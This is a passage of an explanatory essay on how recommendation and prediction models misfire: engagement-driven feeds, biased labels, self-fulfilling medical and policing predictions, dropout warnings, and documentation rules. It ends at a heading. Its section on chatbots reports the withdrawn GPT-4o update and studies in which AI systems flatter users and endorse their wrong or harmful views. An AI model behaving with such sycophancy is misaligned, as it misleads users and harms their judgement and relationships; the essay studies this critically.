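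### What Twitter's algorithm selected

In the model, what people click on can differ from what they want, but it takes data to show whether this happens in practice. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

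The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers normally vary. The algorithm's tweets were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the most recent ones, and among political tweets the difference was 0.75. They were also more hostile to the author's political opponents (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about their own opponents (0.17).

Experiments at Twitter had already shown that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site, so by that measure it was a success. But users rated its selection only slightly higher overall than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The difference for political tweets is still modest, and many users must have liked the ones they got.

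Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets, scoring each by whether the user had said they wanted more tweets like it, and kept the top ten. This feed was happier and less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than the algorithm's. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It reduced hostility towards the reader's own side but not towards opponents. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility and didn't add tweets from the reader's own side.

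The re-ranking had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so it can't show what a whole platform run on stated wishes would look like. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It is also uncertain whether the effects last. The study cites a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of feed ranking on users' hostility towards political opponents over periods of up to three months.

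Epstein and colleagues looked for the source of the mismatch. They collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024, used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values users said they held. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), while posts the algorithm favoured tended not to (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study there was a slight match for Republicans.

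Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, but replies didn't, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their stated values. People often reply to posts that annoy them. If the algorithm treats those replies as a sign of interest, it will show them more annoying posts, which will get more replies. This theory is plausible because the algorithm gives replies a large weight, but there is little direct evidence for it. The researchers recorded only 961 reactions from 149 people, including about 65 replies, and they say the theory still needs a causal test.

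### Chatbots that flatter

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. In a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

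A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, a decision the company now calls wrong.

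The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured thumbs-up clicks, preferences between answers and usage. If people like being flattered, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, and its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. In an experiment described in a 2025 preprint of the study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers set up one version to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and another not to. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves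 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

A developer who followed such ratings would choose the flattering version. But the experiment measured intentions rather than actual apologies, and it compared two chatbots with each other, so it can't show whether people would have done better with no chatbot.

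In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then some talked to an AI while others had no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had expected it to push them apart. The economists suggest that users expect flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments.

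A version of the chatbot with extra flattery brought people together less than the ordinary one, though it didn't leave them further apart than having no chatbot did. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. These results don't contradict Cheng's, since investing money is less personal than a quarrel with a friend, but they suggest that people don't want unlimited flattery.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model on about 400 people, who either discussed political topics with it or got its comments on their emails. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, one had instructions to flatter mildly and one to flatter heavily. In a separate test where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary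 one 60 per cent and the heavily flattering one 9 per cent. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the ordinary and flattering versions about the same, but with only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed small differences.

The three studies are consistent with one another if people dislike a chatbot that contradicts them but gain little from more flattery than they already get. In that case, training on ratings would make a blunt model agree more, but only up to a point, and would do little to correct a model that agreed with everything.

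Ratings may not be the only source of flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites conflicting evidence on whether models already flatter users before any training on human feedback. A model could learn to flatter from the human-written text it trains on, in which case removing thumbs-up data would reduce flattery but not eliminate it.

### Whether asking works better

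If clicks and ratings mislead, a developer could ask people what they want, but the answers can mislead too, because what people say usually has fewer consequences for them than what they choose. Someone who says in a survey that they want documentaries and then watches comedies every night may enjoy comedies and be embarrassed to say so. In an international survey cited by Naveed and Fain, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, yet participants in Naveed and Fain's own experiments gave the most accurate version lower ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change what people say about their values.

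These are good reasons not to treat a survey answer as the truth, but they don't justify relying on clicks instead. Surveys and clicks have different faults, so a platform can use each to check the other. In the table of four feeds, asking a random sample of users whether their visit was worthwhile would distinguish the second feed from the third, even if many of them answered carelessly. A platform could also give more weight to actions that fit what people say, such as likes and reposts, and less to replies.

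Another option is to measure whether people come back. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so visits are better evidence of what people want than the time spent on each one. OpenAI has likewise promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with a feed that people regret using, but it may not help with flattery. People in Cheng's experiment were keener to return to the flattering chatbot, which made them less willing to make up with their friends.

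### Whether preferences are the right target

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that AI systems should not aim simply to satisfy people's preferences, even if those preferences could be measured better. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons. They see preferences as useful evidence of these, but not as something an AI should satisfy for its own sake. They propose that an AI system follow standards that suit its social role and that people with different values could agree on.

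The feed built from stated wishes supports their argument. Users may have been sincere in asking for fewer posts from their political opponents, but a platform could still have good reason not to hide the other side from everyone. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes whatever patients ask for is a bad doctor, even if the patients are satisfied.

A system can also change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if success means satisfying expressed preferences, a system that respects people looks the same as one that has shaped what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a program that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the product. The noisy-rational model can't detect this because it assumes that wants are fixed.

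An obvious objection is that somebody has to write the standards. Preferences at least come from users, whereas a company that overrides them in the name of deeper values could easily impose its own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree on the standards, which is attractive in principle but hard to arrange for a product with hundreds of millions of users. They don't reject preferences altogether, so a developer could keep collecting ratings and use them as one kind of evidence among several.

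Writing down a standard isn't enough either. When OpenAI released the flattering update, its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

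## How a model can be accurate and still entrench bias

Many developers test for bias by comparing a model's errors across groups of people. But they normally count a prediction as an error when it differs from the recorded label, so a biased model can pass the test if the labels are wrong more often for one group than for another.

### A perfect score on faulty records

Suppose two towns, Alder and Birch, each have 1,000 residents, 200 of whom have the same illness. Doctors have diagnosed 180 of them in Alder but only 100 in Birch, where appointments are hard to get. A model that perfectly reproduces these records flags 180 people in Alder and 100 in Birch.

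| | Alder, by the records | Birch, by the records | Alder, in truth | Birch, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Ill people missed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Healthy people flagged | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Over both towns, the model is 100 per cent accurate against the records and 94 per cent accurate against who is actually ill. It misses 120 ill people, 100 of them in Birch. An auditor who has only the records will find no difference in errors between the towns. She might notice that the model flags 18 per cent of people in Alder and 10 per cent in Birch, but the records also show less illness in Birch.

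A model that flagged all 400 ill people would do worse on her test. Its accuracy would be 94 per cent, because 120 of those people have no diagnosis and would be counted as errors. It would seem to flag 2 per cent of the healthy people in Alder (20 of 820) and 11 per cent of those in Birch (100 of 900), so she might well call it biased. A developer could then make the two rates match by training the model not to flag ill people in Birch.

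The same problem affects any fairness test that treats the label as the right answer, whether it compares false positive rates, missed cases or calibration. Such tests mislead when the rate of label errors differs between the groups. If doctors had missed half the cases in both towns, the model would have missed 200 people, but the auditor would have been right that it treated the towns alike. To find a difference, she needs another measure of illness, such as a survey that tests a random sample of residents. Researchers found the bias in the health-cost algorithm in a similar way, by comparing its scores with patients' chronic illnesses instead of their bills.

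Using the model can keep the records wrong. If the health service offers regular check-ups to the people it flags, doctors will confirm the illness in 180 people in Alder and 100 in Birch. The other 100 in Birch still won't have an appointment, and next year's records will seem to support the model again.

### Withholding treatment from patients with a poor outlook

A prediction can also change what happens to people, not just what somebody records about them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour has been growing. Patients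 with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

With invented numbers, and radiotherapy that makes no difference to survival with a slow-growing tumour, the result looks like this.

| Tumour | Patients | Survivors when everyone was treated | Survivors with the model in use |
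|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40 | 20 |

Twenty more people die within six months. Medical researchers usually judge such a model by its discrimination, the share of pairs of one survivor and one non-survivor that it ranks correctly. If ties count as half correct, this share rises from 60 to 71 per cent. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model had improved.

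van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen in a deliberately simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. Before the model arrived, doctors treated everyone or no one, and now they treat only one of the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same. Since treatment changes for only one group, any change in discrimination must come from that group.

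| Whom doctors now treat | Whom they treated before | If discrimination rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good outlook. Those patients get the same treatment as before, so the model's discrimination can rise only if the other patients do worse. If the treatment helps every kind of patient at least a little, withholding it from those with a poor outlook always harms them and never lowers discrimination. This is true however well the model discriminated on old records. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, the discrimination of harmful models sometimes rose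 by more than ten percentage points once they were in use.

Doctors use predictions to help decide whom to treat. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. This is humane if the treatment would be futile, but a forecast of survival doesn't show how much difference treatment would make.

A rule of this kind can also stay in use after the facts behind it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that recommends against ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for anyone whose chance of survival is under 10 per cent. If the model puts stem-cell transplant recipients below that threshold, they stop getting ECMO and their survival may fall further. The technology might later improve enough to save them, but the hospital would have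 no recent cases to show it.

### Calibration before and after

In the radiotherapy example, calibration gives a better warning than discrimination. The model predicted that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20 per cent did. But a common response to drift is to update the model. The updated model would predict 20 per cent, doctors would go on withholding radiotherapy, and the prediction would now be correct, which makes the model stable in the terminology of performative prediction.

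van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated on old records and stays calibrated in use, it has changed nobody's chance of the predicted outcome. In their simple setting the reasoning is short. If the model was right about both groups before and is right about both now, then both groups must be doing as well as they did before. Either doctors treat them as they used to, or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome.

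They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. This goes slightly too far, because the proof covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, survival and calibration would have stayed the same, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects that the policy was meant to reduce.

A prediction that leads to effective help will look wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30 per cent risk of a heart attack and another 100 a 10 per cent risk. Doctors prescribe the high-risk patients a drug that cuts their risk to 12 per cent, which prevents 18 heart attacks. The model now greatly overestimates their risk, and its discrimination falls from 66 to 53 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might switch it off.

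van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that this could be one reason for poor results in use, including those of the sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases. The model might equally just be bad, and its accuracy alone can't settle the question. They also find that guidance from US and European medicines regulators on monitoring AI tools after release concentrates on predictive performance.

The proofs don't cover models with many features, or hospitals where doctors already treated some patients and not others, which is the usual situation. They do show that a rise or fall in accuracy after release can't be interpreted without knowing who gained or lost treatment.

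### Police patrols as an urn

Officers on patrol notice offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, and their presence may also deter some offences. Most of the early research looked only at the first effect.

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) examined drug crime in Oakland, California. Police records put most drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city. Estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly. Lum and Isaac ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police, on the arrest records for each day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols to Black residents' neighbourhoods about twice as often as to White residents', although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. When the researchers assumed that extra patrols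 uncovered 20 per cent more crime wherever they went, the algorithm predicted crime with steadily higher confidence in the places it had already picked.

The survey estimates were national, so they may not fit Oakland well. But *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, where Lum worked, points out that the feedback loop doesn't depend on those estimates. Even records that start out representative become unrepresentative once patrols follow the forecast and find extra crime.

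*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every morning somebody draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

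This model assumes that the police keep only a count of crimes, and that a crime enters the count only if an officer was there to find it. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate, which is generous to the police, and that the aim is to divide patrols in proportion to crime.

If the areas have equal crime, the urn's final mix of colours is random, but on average it equals the starting mix rather than an even split. If A begins with 60 of the 100 balls because it was policed more heavily in the past, it will on average end up with 60 per cent of the patrols.

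If the crime rates differ even slightly, the urn eventually sends the officer to one area only. Suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10 per cent of the time and a visit to B 11 per cent of the time. If *x* is B's current share of the balls, then on average

B's share of new balls = 0.11*x* / [0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)]

B's share of the new balls is always more than its current share, *x*. When B has 50 per cent of the balls, it gets 52.4 per cent of the new ones, and when it has 90 per cent, it gets 90.8 per cent. Its share therefore keeps rising towards 100 per cent, although a fair division would give it about 52 per cent of the patrols.

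However, this can take a very long time. Ignoring chance, an urn that began with 50 balls of each colour would have to grow more than ten billion times larger before B got 90 per cent of the patrols. The loop matters in practice when the gap in crime rates is larger or when old records drop out. Ensign and colleagues simulated both, using Oakland's two areas with the most recorded drug crime and removing 1 per cent of the balls each day. One area had about 57 per cent of the pair's estimated drug crime, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting nearly all the patrols.

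Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can phone the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally and both follow the true crime rate, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60 per cent of the patrols, only three percentage points too many. In simulations of PredPol's algorithm, though, the loop seemed to persist even with many reports.

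### Correcting the loop

As a simple correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the discoveries from places police visit more often. Suppose areas A and B have equal crime, and police find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to either. If they make 90 visits to A and 10 to B, they find nine crimes in A and one in B. They then discard 90 per cent of A's discoveries and 10 per cent of B's, which leaves an average of 0.9 for each area and correctly reflects their equal crime rates.

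The correction changes only the data that goes into the software, so a police force could use it without access to the vendor's code. In the simulations, it brought patrols back to roughly the right proportions. Like counting each randomly chosen welfare inspection as 20 applications, it gives more weight to records that were less likely to be created.

Every area therefore needs some chance of a visit. If a force sends patrols only to the areas with the highest scores, it may make no discoveries elsewhere to give extra weight to. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can also fail if officers are better at finding crime in one area than in another, or if residents differ in how readily they call the police.

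Victims report crime at different rates in different places. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Akpinar and colleagues, who simulated crime in Bogotá using each district's reporting rate. Districts with lower reporting rates got fewer predicted hotspots than their crime warranted. Relying on victims' reports might therefore reduce over-policing in one place while leaving people in another without protection.

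### What happened in real cities

The best-known field test took place in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, report that officers in three police divisions got a daily map of 20 small target areas. An algorithm drew the map on randomly chosen days and a human analyst drew it on the others, and officers didn't know who or what had drawn it. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, not drug arrests.

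The shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when police used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analyst's. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's target areas as inside the analyst's, but the algorithm's areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had a financial interest in the result. They acknowledge that the study can't show whether arrests were already biased under the analyst's maps, and they warn that the result might not hold for software that uses data on arrests, or on crimes where officers have more discretion.

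The trial also wasn't designed to detect the loop. Semsar and colleagues note that it did not examine where patrols would end up after long use. And because the two methods alternated in the same divisions, any extra crime that officers recorded on one day could influence both maps later.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people where police used PredPol every day. In November 2019 the force added two types of burglary to the forecasts, which changed the target areas officers saw. The software kept calculating the old target areas in the background, so Jabri could compare places police were told to patrol with similar places they would have been told to patrol before the change.

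Serious property and violent crime fell by nearly 30 per cent in the target areas, and it did not just move to neighbouring areas. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose. Arrests for serious violence fell among White people but not among Black people, and the extra traffic arrests seemed to be mainly of Black people. The police force didn't track its cars, so Jabri had to infer that officers actually spent more time in the target areas.

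These results suggest that the loop can run in either direction. If patrols deter burglary, fewer burglaries are recorded in that area and the software will tend to send officers elsewhere. If patrols uncover traffic offences, and the software uses those offences, it will tend to send officers back. The urn describes only the second case. The forecasts in Jabri's study used burglary, robbery, car theft, assault and gunfire but not traffic offences, which should have limited the runaway effect, but racial gaps in arrests still widened.

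The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analyses more than 5.9 million real PredPol forecasts for dozens of US police forces. The neighbourhoods the software targeted differed persistently in race and income from those it didn't. This shows that the disparity in the Oakland simulation also occurs in practice, but it doesn't show the cause. Differences in crime, reporting and past policing could all contribute.

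Semsar and colleagues used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of predictive policing and of the older method it replaced, which sends patrols to places with many past crimes. Both methods produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might be worse in the long run. In some versions of the simulation, the feedback loop sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result.

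The evidence for each step of the policing loop is stronger than the evidence that the loop has led to runaway feedback in real cities. Nobody has yet published the data that would settle whether it has. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023), a review of feedback between people and algorithms, says that researchers need records of what the system recommended in each round, how people responded, and how the system was then retrained.

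### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

A model can also predict a sound label well, yet do little to help the people it describes. Wisconsin's dropout warning system may be an example. Since 2012 the state's education department has scored pupils aged about 10 to 14 on their chance of finishing high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues examined the scores of about 215,000 of these pupils. The system uses more than 40 features, including test results, family income, race and facts about the school. It labels about 11 per cent of pupils high-risk and 6 per cent moderate-risk, and advises schools to help the high-risk pupils first.

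The labels sorted pupils well. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70 per cent of high-risk ones. But the scores were too low, especially for White pupils. Among pupils whose true chance of graduating was 80 per cent, White pupils had scores of about 35 per cent and non-White pupils about 60 per cent. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would reach White pupils before non-White pupils who needed help just as much, because the scores were more accurate for non-White pupils. Perdomo and colleagues couldn't tell whether this had widened the gap in graduation rates.

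To test whether the warnings helped, they compared pupils just above and below the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These pupils were almost identical except for the label, so any difference in graduation should come from the label and whatever help it prompted. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12. The effect of being labelled moderate rather than low risk was about 2 points and equally uncertain.

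This is weak evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't show that there was none. It also applies only to pupils near the cut-offs, and help might do more or less for those at greatest risk. The comparison covered only districts where staff looked at the scores at least once a year, so the result can't be explained by staff never looking at them, though some may have looked only once. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the money or guidance to act on a warning. In an earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 Midwestern schools, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but other outcomes, including suspensions and low grades, didn't change.

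The researchers then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about pupils' schools and districts, such as size, spending and average test scores. For each model, they selected the 11 per cent of pupils with the lowest predicted scores. Of the pupils selected using the full model, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those selected using the school and district model.

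The full model is clearly more accurate, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't matter. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each year group, so choosing 11 per cent of them for help means choosing about 7,150. If help raises each chosen pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, about 360 more pupils will graduate, whichever model is used to choose who gets help.

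That conclusion assumes that the help benefits every pupil by the same 5 points. Suppose instead that it enables one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so. Selecting pupils with the full model would then produce about 350 extra on-time graduates, compared with about 290 using the simpler model. But the pupils selected with the simpler model had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been closer to graduating and easier to help. The study found no sign that the benefit differed between groups of pupils, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference.

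In either case, targeting schools requires less data about children and allows help that can't go to one pupil at a time, such as smaller classes. Five Wisconsin schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. The main disadvantage is that it misses struggling pupils in successful districts, although those schools usually have more staff time for them. The approach works only because Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income and race, and the researchers warn against assuming the same of a place like New York City.

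Predictions about individuals can be useful when somebody acts on them. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the programme as a whole, so the advisers may have caused most of the increase.

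## How to test the assumptions, and when to refuse the model

Developers could catch many of these faults early if they wrote down their assumptions and checked them. Mothilal and colleagues asked 22 practitioners, mostly engineers, data scientists and managers, how they do this. Most had no set procedure. They learned about their assumptions as they worked, and usually looked for them only after something surprising happened.

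One technical lead's team makes some assumptions about its data, builds the model, and re-examines a feature if the results are much better than expected. This catches some mistakes, such as a feature that reveals the answer. It can't catch a fault like the hospital algorithm's cost label, because a model with that fault scores about as well as expected on the test.

Some assumptions are so basic that nobody lists them. One developer gave the example that "human behavior can be modeled with numbers", without which there would be no work to do. Other assumptions are recorded in change logs or business documents, in whatever form the writer prefers. A technical lead who reduces each assumption to a short statement admitted to forgetting the reasoning afterwards. A data scientist reported treating language models' safety reports as "terms and conditions".

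The practitioners had answered an open call, and most were men in rich countries, so the interviews can't show how common these habits are. People who volunteer to talk about assumptions probably think about them more than most practitioners do, which suggests that ordinary practice is no better.

Mothilal and colleagues recommend tying each assumption to the conclusion it supports, and asking what the conclusion means, why the chosen action is appropriate, and how that action will achieve the goal. Suppose Joan Pruitt's agency concludes that checking the highest-scored households will reduce payment errors. It assumes that a $57 discrepancy matters but a $55 one doesn't, that checking cases is better than simplifying the form, and that staff will find the error when they look. Each of these is easier to dispute or test than a bare statement that the data are representative.

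### What documentation brings out

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed a standard form for describing a dataset, because none existed. A datasheet explains why its creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. A model card does much the same for a trained model.

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) had engineers think aloud while working with unfamiliar face recognition data, some with a datasheet and some without. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often, and relied on it heavily to understand them.

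A datasheet helps only if somebody has filled it in properly. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports a manual check of 500 model cards, in which 96 per cent lacked the section on bias, risks and limitations and 99 per cent lacked any statement of what the model should not be used for. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 60 per cent of 100 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, covered bias and fairness, though often superficially. The samples evidently differ, so neither study's figures describe model cards in general. In the second sample, over 90 per cent of the cards described the model's architecture, more than covered bias and fairness, and *AdaQE-CG* (2026) also found that documentation favours technical details over limitations and ethics.

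*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle these issues. Companies use documentation and guidelines more than they used to, but many practitioners still lack training and support. The review also calls for regulation that puts accountability ahead of procedural compliance. Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment, so there is little evidence on whether filling in documentation changes what developers build.

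Software might find some of the simpler assumptions automatically. *Towards Automatically Inferring Constraints to Identify Implicit Assumptions in Data Analysis* (2026) describes an unfinished tool that works out what a dataset must look like for an analyst's code to run safely on it. Such a tool could warn an agency that its code goes wrong when the income box is blank, but it couldn't reveal that auditors tend to overlook cash wages.

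### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will soon require developers of high-risk systems to formulate assumptions about what their training and test data "are supposed to measure and represent". These assumptions are very close to the first two premises, that the people on record represent everyone else and that the recorded outcome measures what matters.

The same article requires developers to look for biases and gaps in the data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and must reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. A developer who trained a model on past fraud investigations and recorded the assumption that those cases represented all applicants could still break the rule on representative data.

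High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing, migration and decisions about public benefits. The duties apply to these systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. A 2026 amendment postponed the first date by more than a year and the second by a year.

Several systems with the faults described earlier would fall outside Article 10. The Act generally doesn't treat ranking posts on a social network as high-risk. It isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't have applied to something like Robodebt, which averaged incomes by a fixed formula. The Act does list as high-risk systems that assess eligibility for a benefit, or that help to grant or reclaim it, but lawyers could argue about whether this includes a model that only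 chooses whose claim to check.

Article 10 also doesn't specify how to test an assumption once it is stated. Its main practical benefit may be that a regulator can ask for the developer's documentation and see what the developer claimed the label measured. That would make it harder for the maker of a health algorithm to present medical costs as a measure of health need without anyone noticing.

### Tests beyond the held-out score

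One useful test is to train the same model on several outcomes that could each represent the construct, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with costs and illnesses. Joan's agency could do this with little extra work, because its auditors already record the size and direction of each error. It could train one model to predict any payment error, a second to predict dollars overpaid and a third to predict underpayments, then list the 100 highest-scored households for each.

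If the first two lists share 85 households, the choice between them makes little difference. If the first and third share only 20, the choice of label largely determines whether staff recover money from families or find families who are owed money, and the agency should decide openly which it wants.

Agreement between the lists would be weaker evidence than it looks, because all three labels come from the same auditors. An outcome that somebody else recorded, such as wages reported by employers, would be a better check.

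Sensitivity analysis finds out how wrong an assumption would have to be to change a decision. Suppose audits found errors in 6 per cent of households paid in cash, and the agency checks any group with an error rate above 10 per cent. If auditors miss a share *m* of the errors in these households, then

true error rate = 6% / (1 − *m*)

The true rate reaches 10 per cent when *m* is 40 per cent. The agency only needs to know whether *m* is above or below that figure. Of 500 such households, the auditors passed 470. If they missed 40 per cent of the errors, a second auditor who rechecks those 470 files should find about 20 more. If she finds only two or three, the agency can keep its decision, provided she doesn't tend to miss the same kinds of error as the first auditors.

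### Testing the whole decision

These tests can show that a model measures the right thing, but not that using it does any good. Liu and colleagues argue that introducing a model is a policy change, and that an organisation should evaluate it like any other. Even an accurate model is useless unless its scores change what staff decide and those decisions change what happens to people.

In a large pilot, researchers randomly chose which caseworkers got a tool that recommended the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers who got it largely ignored it. Testing the recommendations on old records would not have predicted this.

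The organisation also needs to compare the model with other ways of spending the money. A model that shares out scarce help may achieve less than hiring more people to give it. Liu and colleagues point out that many agencies buy models developed elsewhere, and that a vendor's test results can be a poor guide to how a model will perform in a new place.

Comparing results before and after a model's introduction is often misleading. Liu and colleagues cite a 67 per cent fall in pretrial detention in New Jersey after the state adopted risk scores for defendants. But they warn that the effect of such scores is hard to separate from that of other reforms, which are often introduced at the same time.

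Random assignment solves this problem. Suppose Joan's state divides 30,000 households at random into three groups of 10,000, and staff check 1,000 households in each group. The results below are invented.

| How staff choose households to check | Errors found | Eligible households that lost benefits because paperwork was late |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 150 | 40 |
| Caseworkers' judgement | 250 | 30 |
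| Model's scores | 450 | 90 |

On held-out records, 60 per cent of the households with the highest scores had an error, so the state might have expected to find 600 errors. Staff found only 450, perhaps because they didn't know what to look for, though this was still far more than caseworkers found by themselves. But the model also picked households that struggled to produce documents in time, and 60 more eligible families lost their benefits than under caseworkers' judgement. A held-out test would not have shown this. The state could keep the scores and give people longer to reply, then run the trial again.

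The trial at Georgia State University, where an advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points, is a success of this kind. It couldn't separate the effect of the data from that of the advisers, but a university that adopts the programme would get both. A third group of students, with the extra advisers but no data, would have shown what the predictions added.

Georgia State was one of eleven universities in the experiment, and the evaluators found no clear effect across all eleven, so another university shouldn't expect the same 7 points. A mistaken prediction in this programme leads to little more than an unnecessary meeting for the student, so a university can reasonably try it and see whether it helps. Trying out a model is much harder to justify when its mistakes are false accusations of fraud.

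### Whether to repair or refuse

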